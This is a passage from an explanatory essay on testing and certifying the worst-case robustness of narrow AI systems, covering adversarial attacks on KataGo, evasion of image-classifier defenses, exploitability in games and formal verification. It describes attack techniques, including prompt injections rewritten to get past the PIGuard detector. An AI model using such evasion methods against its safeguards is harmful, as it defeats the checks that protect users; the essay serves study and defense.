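The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the idea that convolution itself causes the weakness, but much of Wu's explanation could still be right. A network that can combine information from the whole board may still learn a local rule for judging groups if that rule gives the right answer in nearly all its training games. The nine rounds fit this explanation, because the network kept failing when the shape inside the ring changed, even though that shape makes little difference to the correct defense.

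Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because copies of one network share its mistakes and rarely expose them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. A program trained in either way might discover rings without anyone pointing them out, but the researchers did not try these methods on Go.

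Self-play alone does not easily explain the weakness, because the convolutional network in Ju and colleagues' study learned from human games and still lost to the attacker about 70 percent of the time from positions with rings. Rings that decide the game are also rare between strong human players, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both kinds of network. Yet the networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked had been trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones. Part of the problem may therefore be how deep networks in general apply what they learn to unusual cases, a possibility that Tseng and colleagues leave open.

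An online post about the original attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker, however many its developers fixed. The later results fall between the two. The errors that attackers found were mostly of one kind, since every new attack except the gift was a ring, but some rings still worked after nine rounds of repair.

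### What the repairs achieved

Defending against any single attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the network and 5,114 to train the attackers, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the network needed 14 GPU-days to get about as good as it would get against the original attacker, which had taken more than 2,200 to train. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce the attacks, so they recommend work on more efficient ways to find them.

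The repairs also made KataGo harder to beat. The table shows the highest win rate Tseng and colleagues report for an attacker against each network.

| Network | At 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no practice on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 35% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

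The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise between December and May doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. But an attacker could still win most games against the unrepaired network at ten million visits, and none of the new attackers did as well even at 65,536 visits.

New attacks also took more computation than attacks on the undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary of its work. The oblong ring took 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. Most of the 3,671 GPU-days went into earlier attackers, though, and anyone who already has one can build on it, as Tseng and colleagues did. A human expert also learned to carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

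All three defenses failed by the standard of human skill. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could save the game almost every time, either by capturing the stones inside the ring or by not offering the gift.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest not freezing the program, so that it keeps learning while it is under attack.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger design that month, but the researchers did not test it, which would have required adapting their attack software. KataGo's training notes list a very strong, even larger network added in April 2026, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games.

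In the summer of 2026, KataGo also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes players' games, reported in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that its analysis had become much stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Transformers evidently suit Go better than the first experiment suggested.

These improvements are in ordinary play. KataGo's published ratings come from games between its own networks, and games between two networks that misjudge rings in the same way will rarely reveal the error. A stronger network is also not necessarily more robust. The May 2024 network was slightly stronger than its predecessor and still lost most of its games to the oblong ring. The newer networks may handle rings better, especially if their training has continued to include rings. Ke Jie said in a livestream in August 2026 that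 people can beat the best programs by playing nonsense, which suggests otherwise, but his comment is weak evidence about any particular network.

Games against the old attackers would not settle the matter, because KataGo had learned to beat each of those before a retrained one defeated it. Retraining an attacker against one of the 2026 networks would be more informative. The larger networks take longer to run, so this would probably take more than the 293 GPU-days that were enough in 2024.

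## What does it prove when an attack fails?

The attackers that beat KataGo found rings of stones because their training rewarded positions that KataGo handled badly. Testers can likewise search for inputs on which a system fails, instead of sampling the inputs it will normally receive. Searching finds failures much faster than sampling, but it is harder to say what the testers have learned when the search finds nothing.

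### Learning from weaker versions

A search for rare failures has little to guide it at first. If a simulated car crashes on one track in 100,000, nearly every test drive ends well and reveals little about where the crashes are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using the weaker versions that a program goes through as it learns by trial and error. Those versions fail often, so the group trained a second network on their failures to predict from the starting conditions how likely a failure was. They then tested the finished program on the starting conditions that the network rated most dangerous.

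DeepMind (2019) tested a guided search for failures on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. The search needed 198 times fewer test runs than random testing to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. DeepMind summarized the gain as minutes instead of days. Random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computation as training had.

Even a rough predictor helps a lot. Suppose it marks 1 percent of tracks as risky, and 90 percent of crashes happen on those. A tester who drives only the marked tracks will see a crash about every 1,100 drives instead of every 100,000. The tester can still estimate the ordinary crash rate by including some unmarked tracks and weighting each crash by *P(x)*/*Q(x)*, where *P(x)* is how often track *x* comes up in normal use and *Q(x)* is how often it comes up in the test.

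The method assumes that the finished program fails in roughly the same places as its weaker versions, which isn't always true. Tseng and colleagues found that Go networks became more vulnerable to the ring attack as they got stronger, and a predictor trained on early versions might have rated those positions as safe.

Testers can also search for failures without a predictor, by gradually changing the test to make the program do worse. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes such a search over the layouts of 3D mazes. Programs that matched human performance on average still failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes.

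### What a failed search leaves open

After trying the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, a tester knows the largest loss among them. The worst-case loss over all allowed inputs *A* is at least that large:

max over *i* of ℓ(*f(x*ᵢ*)*, *y(x*ᵢ*)*) ≤ max over *x* in *A* of ℓ(*f(x)*, *y(x)*)

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and raises the lower bound on how badly the system can fail. A failed attack leaves the true worst case unknown, and it could be anywhere above that bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where an attacker has to show only one way past a defense but a defender has to show that there is none. A failed search also doesn't limit the failure rate, as a random test with no failures does, because its inputs are not a random sample of any population.

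A failed attack can be evidence that a system has no serious weakness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find one if it existed. Suppose the developers of a classifier think there is a 50 percent chance that it has a serious weakness. If their attack would find such a weakness 95 percent of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If the attack would find it only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 44 percent, so the developers have learned very little. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new defense, but how earlier defenses fared gives some idea of it.

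### Defenses that only stopped the attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as working against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and none came with a proof. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The group broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, reducing the accuracy of four to 0 percent.

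A simple defense of this kind would round each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. But 108 becomes 112, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 can still alter the classifier's input considerably, and lacks only a gradient to show which changes to make. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the defense as usual, but computed the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough to follow. Against defenses that alter each picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

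They also listed symptoms of an attack that is failing for the wrong reason. One is that an attack with a single step beats one with many, and another is that an attacker who can't see the gradient beats one who can. Random guessing may also find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Finally, an attack is at fault if it fails even with no limit on how much it can change the picture, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

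The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues was one of the two defenses that didn't hide their gradients. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

### Adaptive attacks that weren't adaptive enough

The obvious lesson was that developers should test each defense with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses had been tested this way in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most of the thirteen had added no robustness.

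The successful attacks required no new techniques. They were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and usually came close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximize a quantity that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed to find one. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump so much that the gradient is meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks that use only the model's scores can work when the gradient doesn't help.

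Weak attacks also made adversarial training less effective. Several developers combined their defense with adversarial training and reported that the two together were stronger. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the networks had been trained against an attack that often failed to find adversarial examples.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty published defenses that researchers had broken by 2025. That number alone could be misleading, since people write papers about the defenses they break. The nine from ICLR are better evidence because they were all the defenses of their kind at one conference. Seven of them had withstood their developers' own attacks and then failed against someone else's, so the developers' attacks evidently had a low detection rate.

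### A standard set of attacks

One response was to take the choice of attack away from the developer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Two are versions of the iterated gradient attack that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget *ε*. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the picture with the highest loss so far. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use the gradient and makes up to 5,000 tries per picture.

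AutoAttack also corrects for a weakness in the usual loss. Suppose the correct label's score leads its nearest rival by 5. The rival then has a probability of under 1 percent, and the gradient is small but usable. If the developers multiply every score by 100, every picture keeps its label, but the lead grows to 500 and the rival's probability falls to around 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds that to zero, the gradient disappears and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense in nearly this state, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better. One of their gradient attacks therefore divides the lead by another difference between scores, so that multiplying all the scores has no effect.

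Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percent lower for 13 classifiers. Even so, they recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defenses.

It is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Current advice is to supplement it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* repeats a 2019 checklist that includes adaptive attacks, a variety of methods, and a check that each attack has run until it stopped improving. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that a network's measured robustness still depends heavily on the attack's settings and details of the code.

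A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defense designed later. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and email that an AI agent reads, and PIGuard is a narrow classifier that detects such instructions. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed collection when protecting an agent based on GPT-4o mini. When a language model rewrote the instructions to get past it, with only a few tries, 28 percent of the attacks succeeded. Some of the ten defenses in the study held up against rewritten attacks, especially those that restrict the system around the model, which is a more impressive result than PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed collection.

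### Exploitability

For games, there is an exact definition of what an attack is trying to measure. Let *u(σ, π)* be the average payoff to an attacker with strategy *σ* against a fixed player with strategy *π*, and let *v* be the payoff that the best attacker would get against perfect play. The exploitability of *π* is

*E(π)* = max over *σ* of *u(σ, π)* − *v*

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and the players take each side equally often, *v* is 0. An attacker that wins a share *w* of its games has a payoff of *w* − (1 − *w*), or 2*w* − 1.

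Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A tester who tried only rock would win a quarter of the rounds and lose a quarter, for a payoff of 0, and might conclude that the player was perfect.

Testers of a Go program are in a similar position, because they can't compute the maximum over all strategies, as people can for some poker games. They can train one attacker, as Wang and colleagues did. That attacker is one of the strategies over which the maximum is taken, so its payoff minus *v* is a lower bound on the true exploitability. Testers can't tell from the result how far below the true value this bound is.

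In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) checked their training method against close-to-perfect players in seven small games where the exact answer was known. It recovered between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of the true exploitability. They then attacked two versions of a replica of AlphaZero in Go, each examining 800 positions per move. The attacker won about 20 percent of its games against one version and 40 percent against the other, which are payoffs of −0.6 and −0.2 by the formula. Exploitability can't be negative, so these attacks established nothing about how exploitable either version was.

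The group then trained the attacker in stages, first against a replica that barely searched and then against versions that searched progressively more. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent at 800 visits, where they estimate that the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional. The lower bounds are now 0.8 and 0.3. The replica was frozen, so the improvement came from the attack alone, and a team that had stopped after its first attempt could have reported that the Go program was robust.

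Researchers attacked Slumbot, a strong poker program, with a simple search that could choose among 56 bet sizes. The search won 0.763 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). When they restricted the same search to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, it won 3.763. The unrestricted search could have checked and called too, but it made mistakes in those rounds that the restriction happened to prevent.

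A successful attack can also hide other weaknesses. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a reader noted that the attack on the AlphaZero replica seemed to exploit a mistake about passing at the end of the game, much like the first attack on KataGo. If the researchers had fixed that mistake and kept searching, they might have found the ring. The reader suggested that a search should produce a list of different exploits instead of stopping at the easiest one.

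### Even opponents and uneven weaknesses

Two programs can be evenly matched in ordinary play but differ greatly in how exploitable they are. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays directly from its network without searching. Rubin's program samples possible hands and decks for its opponent and searches over its own plans for the turn. With no special knowledge of ByteRL's deck, it won 50.5 percent of their games. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1 percent of its games, while the one trained against the searching program won 61.9 percent.

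The searching program may not be exactly 28 points less exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds and the true gap could be larger or smaller. The attack was first developed against ByteRL, and one designed for an opponent that searches might do better. Rubin also ran it only once per program, and the version of the searching program he attacked sampled fewer possibilities than the one that had played ByteRL and knew its opponent's deck. Still, ByteRL's 90 percent reflects a real weakness that no number of even matches would have revealed.

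*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers trained attackers to slightly distort the sensor readings of simulated walking and running robots. They tried 432 combinations of training settings, such as the attacker's learning rate, against each of six defenses. Earlier studies had typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers. The strongest 5 percent of combinations for each defense overlapped little with those for the others. Settings that broke one defense often did nothing to another, so a developer who borrows settings from an earlier paper may be testing with a weak attack.

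Results also depended on the kind of attacker. On a two-legged walking task, one defended robot scored 4,701 points under the strongest attack of one kind but only 1,624 under the strongest of another. Averages were also misleading, because the robot with the best average over the 432 attacks had a few catastrophic results, while another with a lower average had none. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few percent. By the single worst result, their own defense did best on all three simulated robots, but on one of them an older defense did better once the average covered more than the worst 2 percent of attacks.

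### The cost of an attack

Developers whose attacks have failed can report how much effort they spent trying to break their system, but they can't truthfully say that it is robust. For the road-sign classifier, they might usefully report that a specialist with the parameters and source code worked for three weeks, ran AutoAttack and several attacks designed for this classifier, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels. They might add that the best attack still left 70 percent of 1,000 test signs correctly labeled. These details matter because the specialist would probably have done worse without the parameters and better with a larger budget.

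For a program that plays games, a statement about a failed attack should also include the computation used. Wang and colleagues reported their attackers' training and playing time along with the win rates, partly because a win that comes only from more computation reveals no particular weakness.

Exploitability measures how much a player loses in the worst case, not how hard it is to learn to exploit that player. Timbers and colleagues compared two players of Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. One always folded, and the other used a reasonable but unfinished strategy. Their exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker learned much sooner how to exploit the player that always folded. A carmaker worried about attacks by bored teenagers would care about that difference, even though the worst case is no better.

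Like other attack results, measurements of computation can only set an upper limit on how much an attack needs. An attack that succeeds after 1,000 hours of computation shows that 1,000 hours is enough, but if an attack fails after 1,000 hours, a cleverer one might still succeed in ten. Most of the computation is also spent before the first success. Finding the ring took a great deal of computation, but people can now build it by hand.

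Attacks also take less work as attackers get better tools. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real implementations of image-classifier defenses and asked them to write attacks. The most successful agent broke 21 percent. Another broke 75 percent of a set of 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13 percent of the real ones, where the code was messy. Those agents used models from early 2025 or before, and AI agents have since become far better at working with unfamiliar code. A defense that would have taken a specialist three weeks to break in 2020 may now take an agent an afternoon, so any estimate of the effort an attack requires should include the date it was made.

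## When can the worst case be proved?

For some narrow systems, engineers can prove that no input in a stated region makes the system misbehave. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Unlike a series of failed attacks, a certificate covers the inputs in that region that no one has tried, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the input.

### Five numbers and a turn

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers worried was too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

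A network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them had produced a failure, the 3/*n* rule would limit the failure rate to 2 in a million under the simulated conditions. Even with only five inputs, nobody can test every combination of values. A grid with 100 values for each input has ten billion points, and the network could still fail between them.

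Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements about whole ranges of these inputs at once. They could do this partly because the inputs have a plain physical meaning, so they could specify exactly what the networks should do. One property is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying toward the drone, and both aircraft are fast.

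### Splitting each unit into two cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units of a common type called a ReLU. A unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Either way, its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether any input satisfies a given list of linear conditions.

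Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that there is none. For example, a tiny network might take one number *x* between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The property to prove is that the result never exceeds 1. If only the first unit is on, the result is *x*, which can't be above 1. If only the second is on, the result is −*x*, which can't be either. If both are on or both are off, *x* must be 0, and so is the result. None of the four cases allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x*.

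A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. While searching, it lets units break the on/off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if five repairs fail to settle it. It also tracks the range of each unit's sum. If a unit's sum stays between 2 and 7 for all the inputs being considered, for example, that unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

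In 171 checks of ten properties, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Proving the head-on property for all 42 networks tested took just under eight hours. Proving that one network answers "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away, within certain angles, took 50 hours. One of the violations was an input on which a network's advice disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

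### What verification programs can handle now

Such checks are now routine for networks of this size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 programs in this year's competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in the other 47. The limit was 116 seconds per check, and many took only a few seconds. The overall runner-up was a program its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

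The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the 3,373 checks in the main track, some of which involved much larger networks than ACAS Xu. It proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, where the allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. Other designs are harder to verify. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, although the allowed change was only one brightness level. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks, and the people who proposed the transformer task had warned that it might not expose false proofs.

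One task, similar to the road-sign classifier, used three networks that recognize German traffic signs, with budgets from 1 to 15 for each pixel value. No program proved any of the 45 properties. The winner found violations of 36, and the other nine remain open. These networks have fewer than 2 million parameters, so parameter count alone does not determine how hard a proof is.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels, the better of two such networks in the competition's materials labeled 57.2 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labeled correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the budget would alter the label, was 35.5 percent. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard was 75.3 percent accurate under attack with the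 same budget. A better attack could lower that figure, whereas no attack within the budget can push the first network's accuracy on the test pictures below 35.5 percent if the proofs are sound.

### Averaging over noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes a different approach that doesn't analyze the network. It builds a new classifier around any existing one. To label a picture, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

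Let *p_A* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and *p_B* the probability that it receives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label stays the same for every change to the picture whose length is less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, *p_A* is 0.99 and *p_B* is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

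The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most of those copies are about as likely as before. The attacker does best if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, as in the isoperimetric theorem. Even then, moving the picture by 1.0 in this example only lowers the winning label's probability from 99 to 63 percent, so it still wins. At 1.16 the probability falls to 50 percent. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the original classifier.

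Nobody can compute *p_A* exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from a random sample of noisy copies. This is ordinary random testing, but an adversary can't undermine it by choosing unusual inputs, because the developers draw the noise themselves. The sample size limits the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, developers can be 99.9 percent confident that *p_A* is above 0.9993. With *σ* at 0.5, that allows a radius of at most 1.6. A larger *σ* would allow a larger radius but hide more of the image under noise.

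The formula holds for any network, so smoothing works with very large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 552-million-parameter model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an ImageNet image and a 305-million-parameter model to label the result. It also uses more than one noise level, because no single level gives good results for both small and large radii.

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019. The table compares the original ImageNet results with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), whose method also removes the noise before classifying.

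| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |

The 2025 classifier's certified accuracy was still 56 percent at a radius of 1.5 but zero at 2.0. The drop is probably so sudden because the noise level and sample size limit how large a radius can be certified. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79 percent, well below the 91 percent of the best ordinary ImageNet network.

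### What the radius leaves out

A radius of 1.0 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that within it an attacker could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A change of that size spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture alters each value by less than one level. Changing every value by one full level, roughly what made the classifier label the panda a gibbon, has a length of about 1.5, so the radius of 1.16 in the worked example would not cover it.

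Stickers are much further outside the certified range. If a sticker covers 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a small road-sign picture and changes their values by half the full range, the length of the change is about 6. Rotating the sign or moving the camera slightly can also change many pixels by large amounts. Researchers can certify such changes separately, but so far the certified ranges are often tiny. In one of the competition's tasks, which involves a camera moving indoors, the examples of allowed movement are 0.01 millimeters and 0.00025 degrees.

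A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is right. This matters when the car calculates a certificate for each picture it receives, because an attacker may already have changed the picture. The certificate then describes the region around the changed picture instead of the original. If the attacker has changed the picture enough, the car may calculate a certificate with a large radius for the wrong label.

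*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) fairly summarizes the method's limits: it can certify only against small attacks, and doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A certified accuracy of 64 percent is also an average over test photographs. The worst case among nearby images is known for 64 percent of those photographs, but not for the rest.

### A poker strategy with almost no weakness

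Researchers have calculated the worst case against every possible opponent in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker that people play seriously, with two players, fixed bet sizes and a fixed number of raises. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy whose exploitability, the most it can lose on average to any opponent, is 0.000986 big blinds per game, slightly less than a thousandth of the standard bet.

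"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" illustrates how small the strategy's worst-case average loss is with an opponent who knows its every weakness and never makes a mistake. The opponent plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Results vary so much with luck that after all these games, about 61 million, the opponent would still have about a one in twenty chance of not being ahead.

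The strategy came from self-play, as KataGo's did. But the poker algorithm, CFR+, went through the entire game tree in every round, while KataGo learned only from positions that came up in its games. At each decision, CFR+ recorded how much better each action would have done and shifted toward the better ones. It therefore corrected mistakes even in situations that good players would never reach. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

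To find the exploitability, a program then has to work out how the best possible opponent would play. In principle, it can work backward from the end of the game. At the opponent's last decision, the program compares the average payoff of each option against the known strategy and keeps the highest. That payoff becomes the value of reaching the decision, and the program moves back one step. The opponent can't see the other player's cards, so it must choose the same action in every situation that looks the same to it. Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of this calculation that still gives the true maximum, not just a lower bound.

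The poker game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷² positions. A computer that could go through all the poker states in one second would need more than 10¹⁵⁴ seconds to go through the Go positions at the same speed.

Testers of a frozen Go program could skip many positions, since they need to follow only the replies the program would make. But they would still have to consider every move the attacker could choose. With just 100 options on each of 50 turns, the attacker has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves. Even if many of these led to the same position, there would still be far too many positions to check, and KataGo would need to run its search at each one.

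### What makes a proof possible

The proofs in these examples depended on a property that someone could write down exactly and a set of inputs that a program could cover. The systems also have narrow tasks, but so do systems for which no such proof exists.

A program can check every input if there are few enough, as with the poker states or the traffic light controller's 1,024 sensor readings. It can also cover infinitely many inputs if the system behaves regularly enough. An ACAS Xu network consists of linear pieces, so Reluplex can rule out violations on a whole piece at once. Smoothing makes any classifier regular by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input, so the winning label's probability can't change abruptly.

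Go meets only one of these conditions. Its rules define a win exactly, but it has too many positions to check. Telling birds from bicycles meets neither, because there are too many possible pictures and nobody can write down a formula that picks out the ones showing a bird. Researchers therefore prove a substitute property, that small changes to a given photograph don't change the label the system gives it.

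ACAS Xu would lose its advantage if it received a camera picture of the intruder instead of five numbers, although its task would be just as narrow. The head-on property would then have to cover every picture of an aircraft approaching from straight ahead, in any weather and against any background. No one knows how to define that set exactly.

### Proofs of the wrong property

A proof can be correct without guaranteeing what people care about. The head-on property of ACAS Xu rules out only the answer "clear of conflict." A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, even if turning left led straight into the intruder. The property also doesn't apply when the intruder is 1,400 feet away.

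The system is meant to prevent collisions, and whether one happens depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most verification studies of these networks had examined only single answers. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backward from collisions to see whether the aircraft could have started from a safe position. When they couldn't prove that the system was safe, they made the cells smaller, until they found cases in which the original system also had collisions. Years of correct proofs about single answers had not revealed these collisions, although the networks were an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about any system in use.

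A written property can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues found 36 violations, and 35 were of a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They later accepted this behavior. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn after the danger has passed.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, but many verification programs reason as if the arithmetic were exact. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They darkened test images until a verification program could only just prove that a network's label was safe, then searched the region that the program had declared free of mislabeled pictures. They tried 64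 images with five ways of running the same network on ordinary and graphics processors, and found a mislabeled picture in 82 of the 320 cases.

Jia and Rinard looked for images at the edge of what the program could prove, so their success rate doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports mislabeled pictures inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

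Rounding is probably a minor concern for a carmaker worried about stickers, since someone at the roadside can't control pixel values to seven decimal places. It is more serious when the carmaker doesn't trust the network's supplier. Jia and Rinard also built networks designed to exploit rounding, and a second verification program wrongly certified them as robust.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property for a slightly larger region than necessary doesn't guarantee that it holds, because rounding errors can be larger than the added margin. A verification program can instead allow for the largest possible rounding error at every step. The proof then holds only for particular ways of running the network, and a faster method of doing the same calculation may invalidate it. Developers can also restrict the network's numbers to fixed steps, so that rounding errors don't accumulate.

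Verification programs can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, while another entrant gave 955, many because of a late bug in how it reported violations. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organizers hope to eventually require entrants to produce proofs for the properties they claim to have verified.

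## Can the adversary be kept out, or the damage kept small?

Few narrow systems come with a proof about their worst-case behavior, and failed attacks are weak evidence about it. This may not matter if no adversary can reach the system, or if its worst answer does little damage. Both conditions depend heavily on where people use the system.

### Who supplies the inputs

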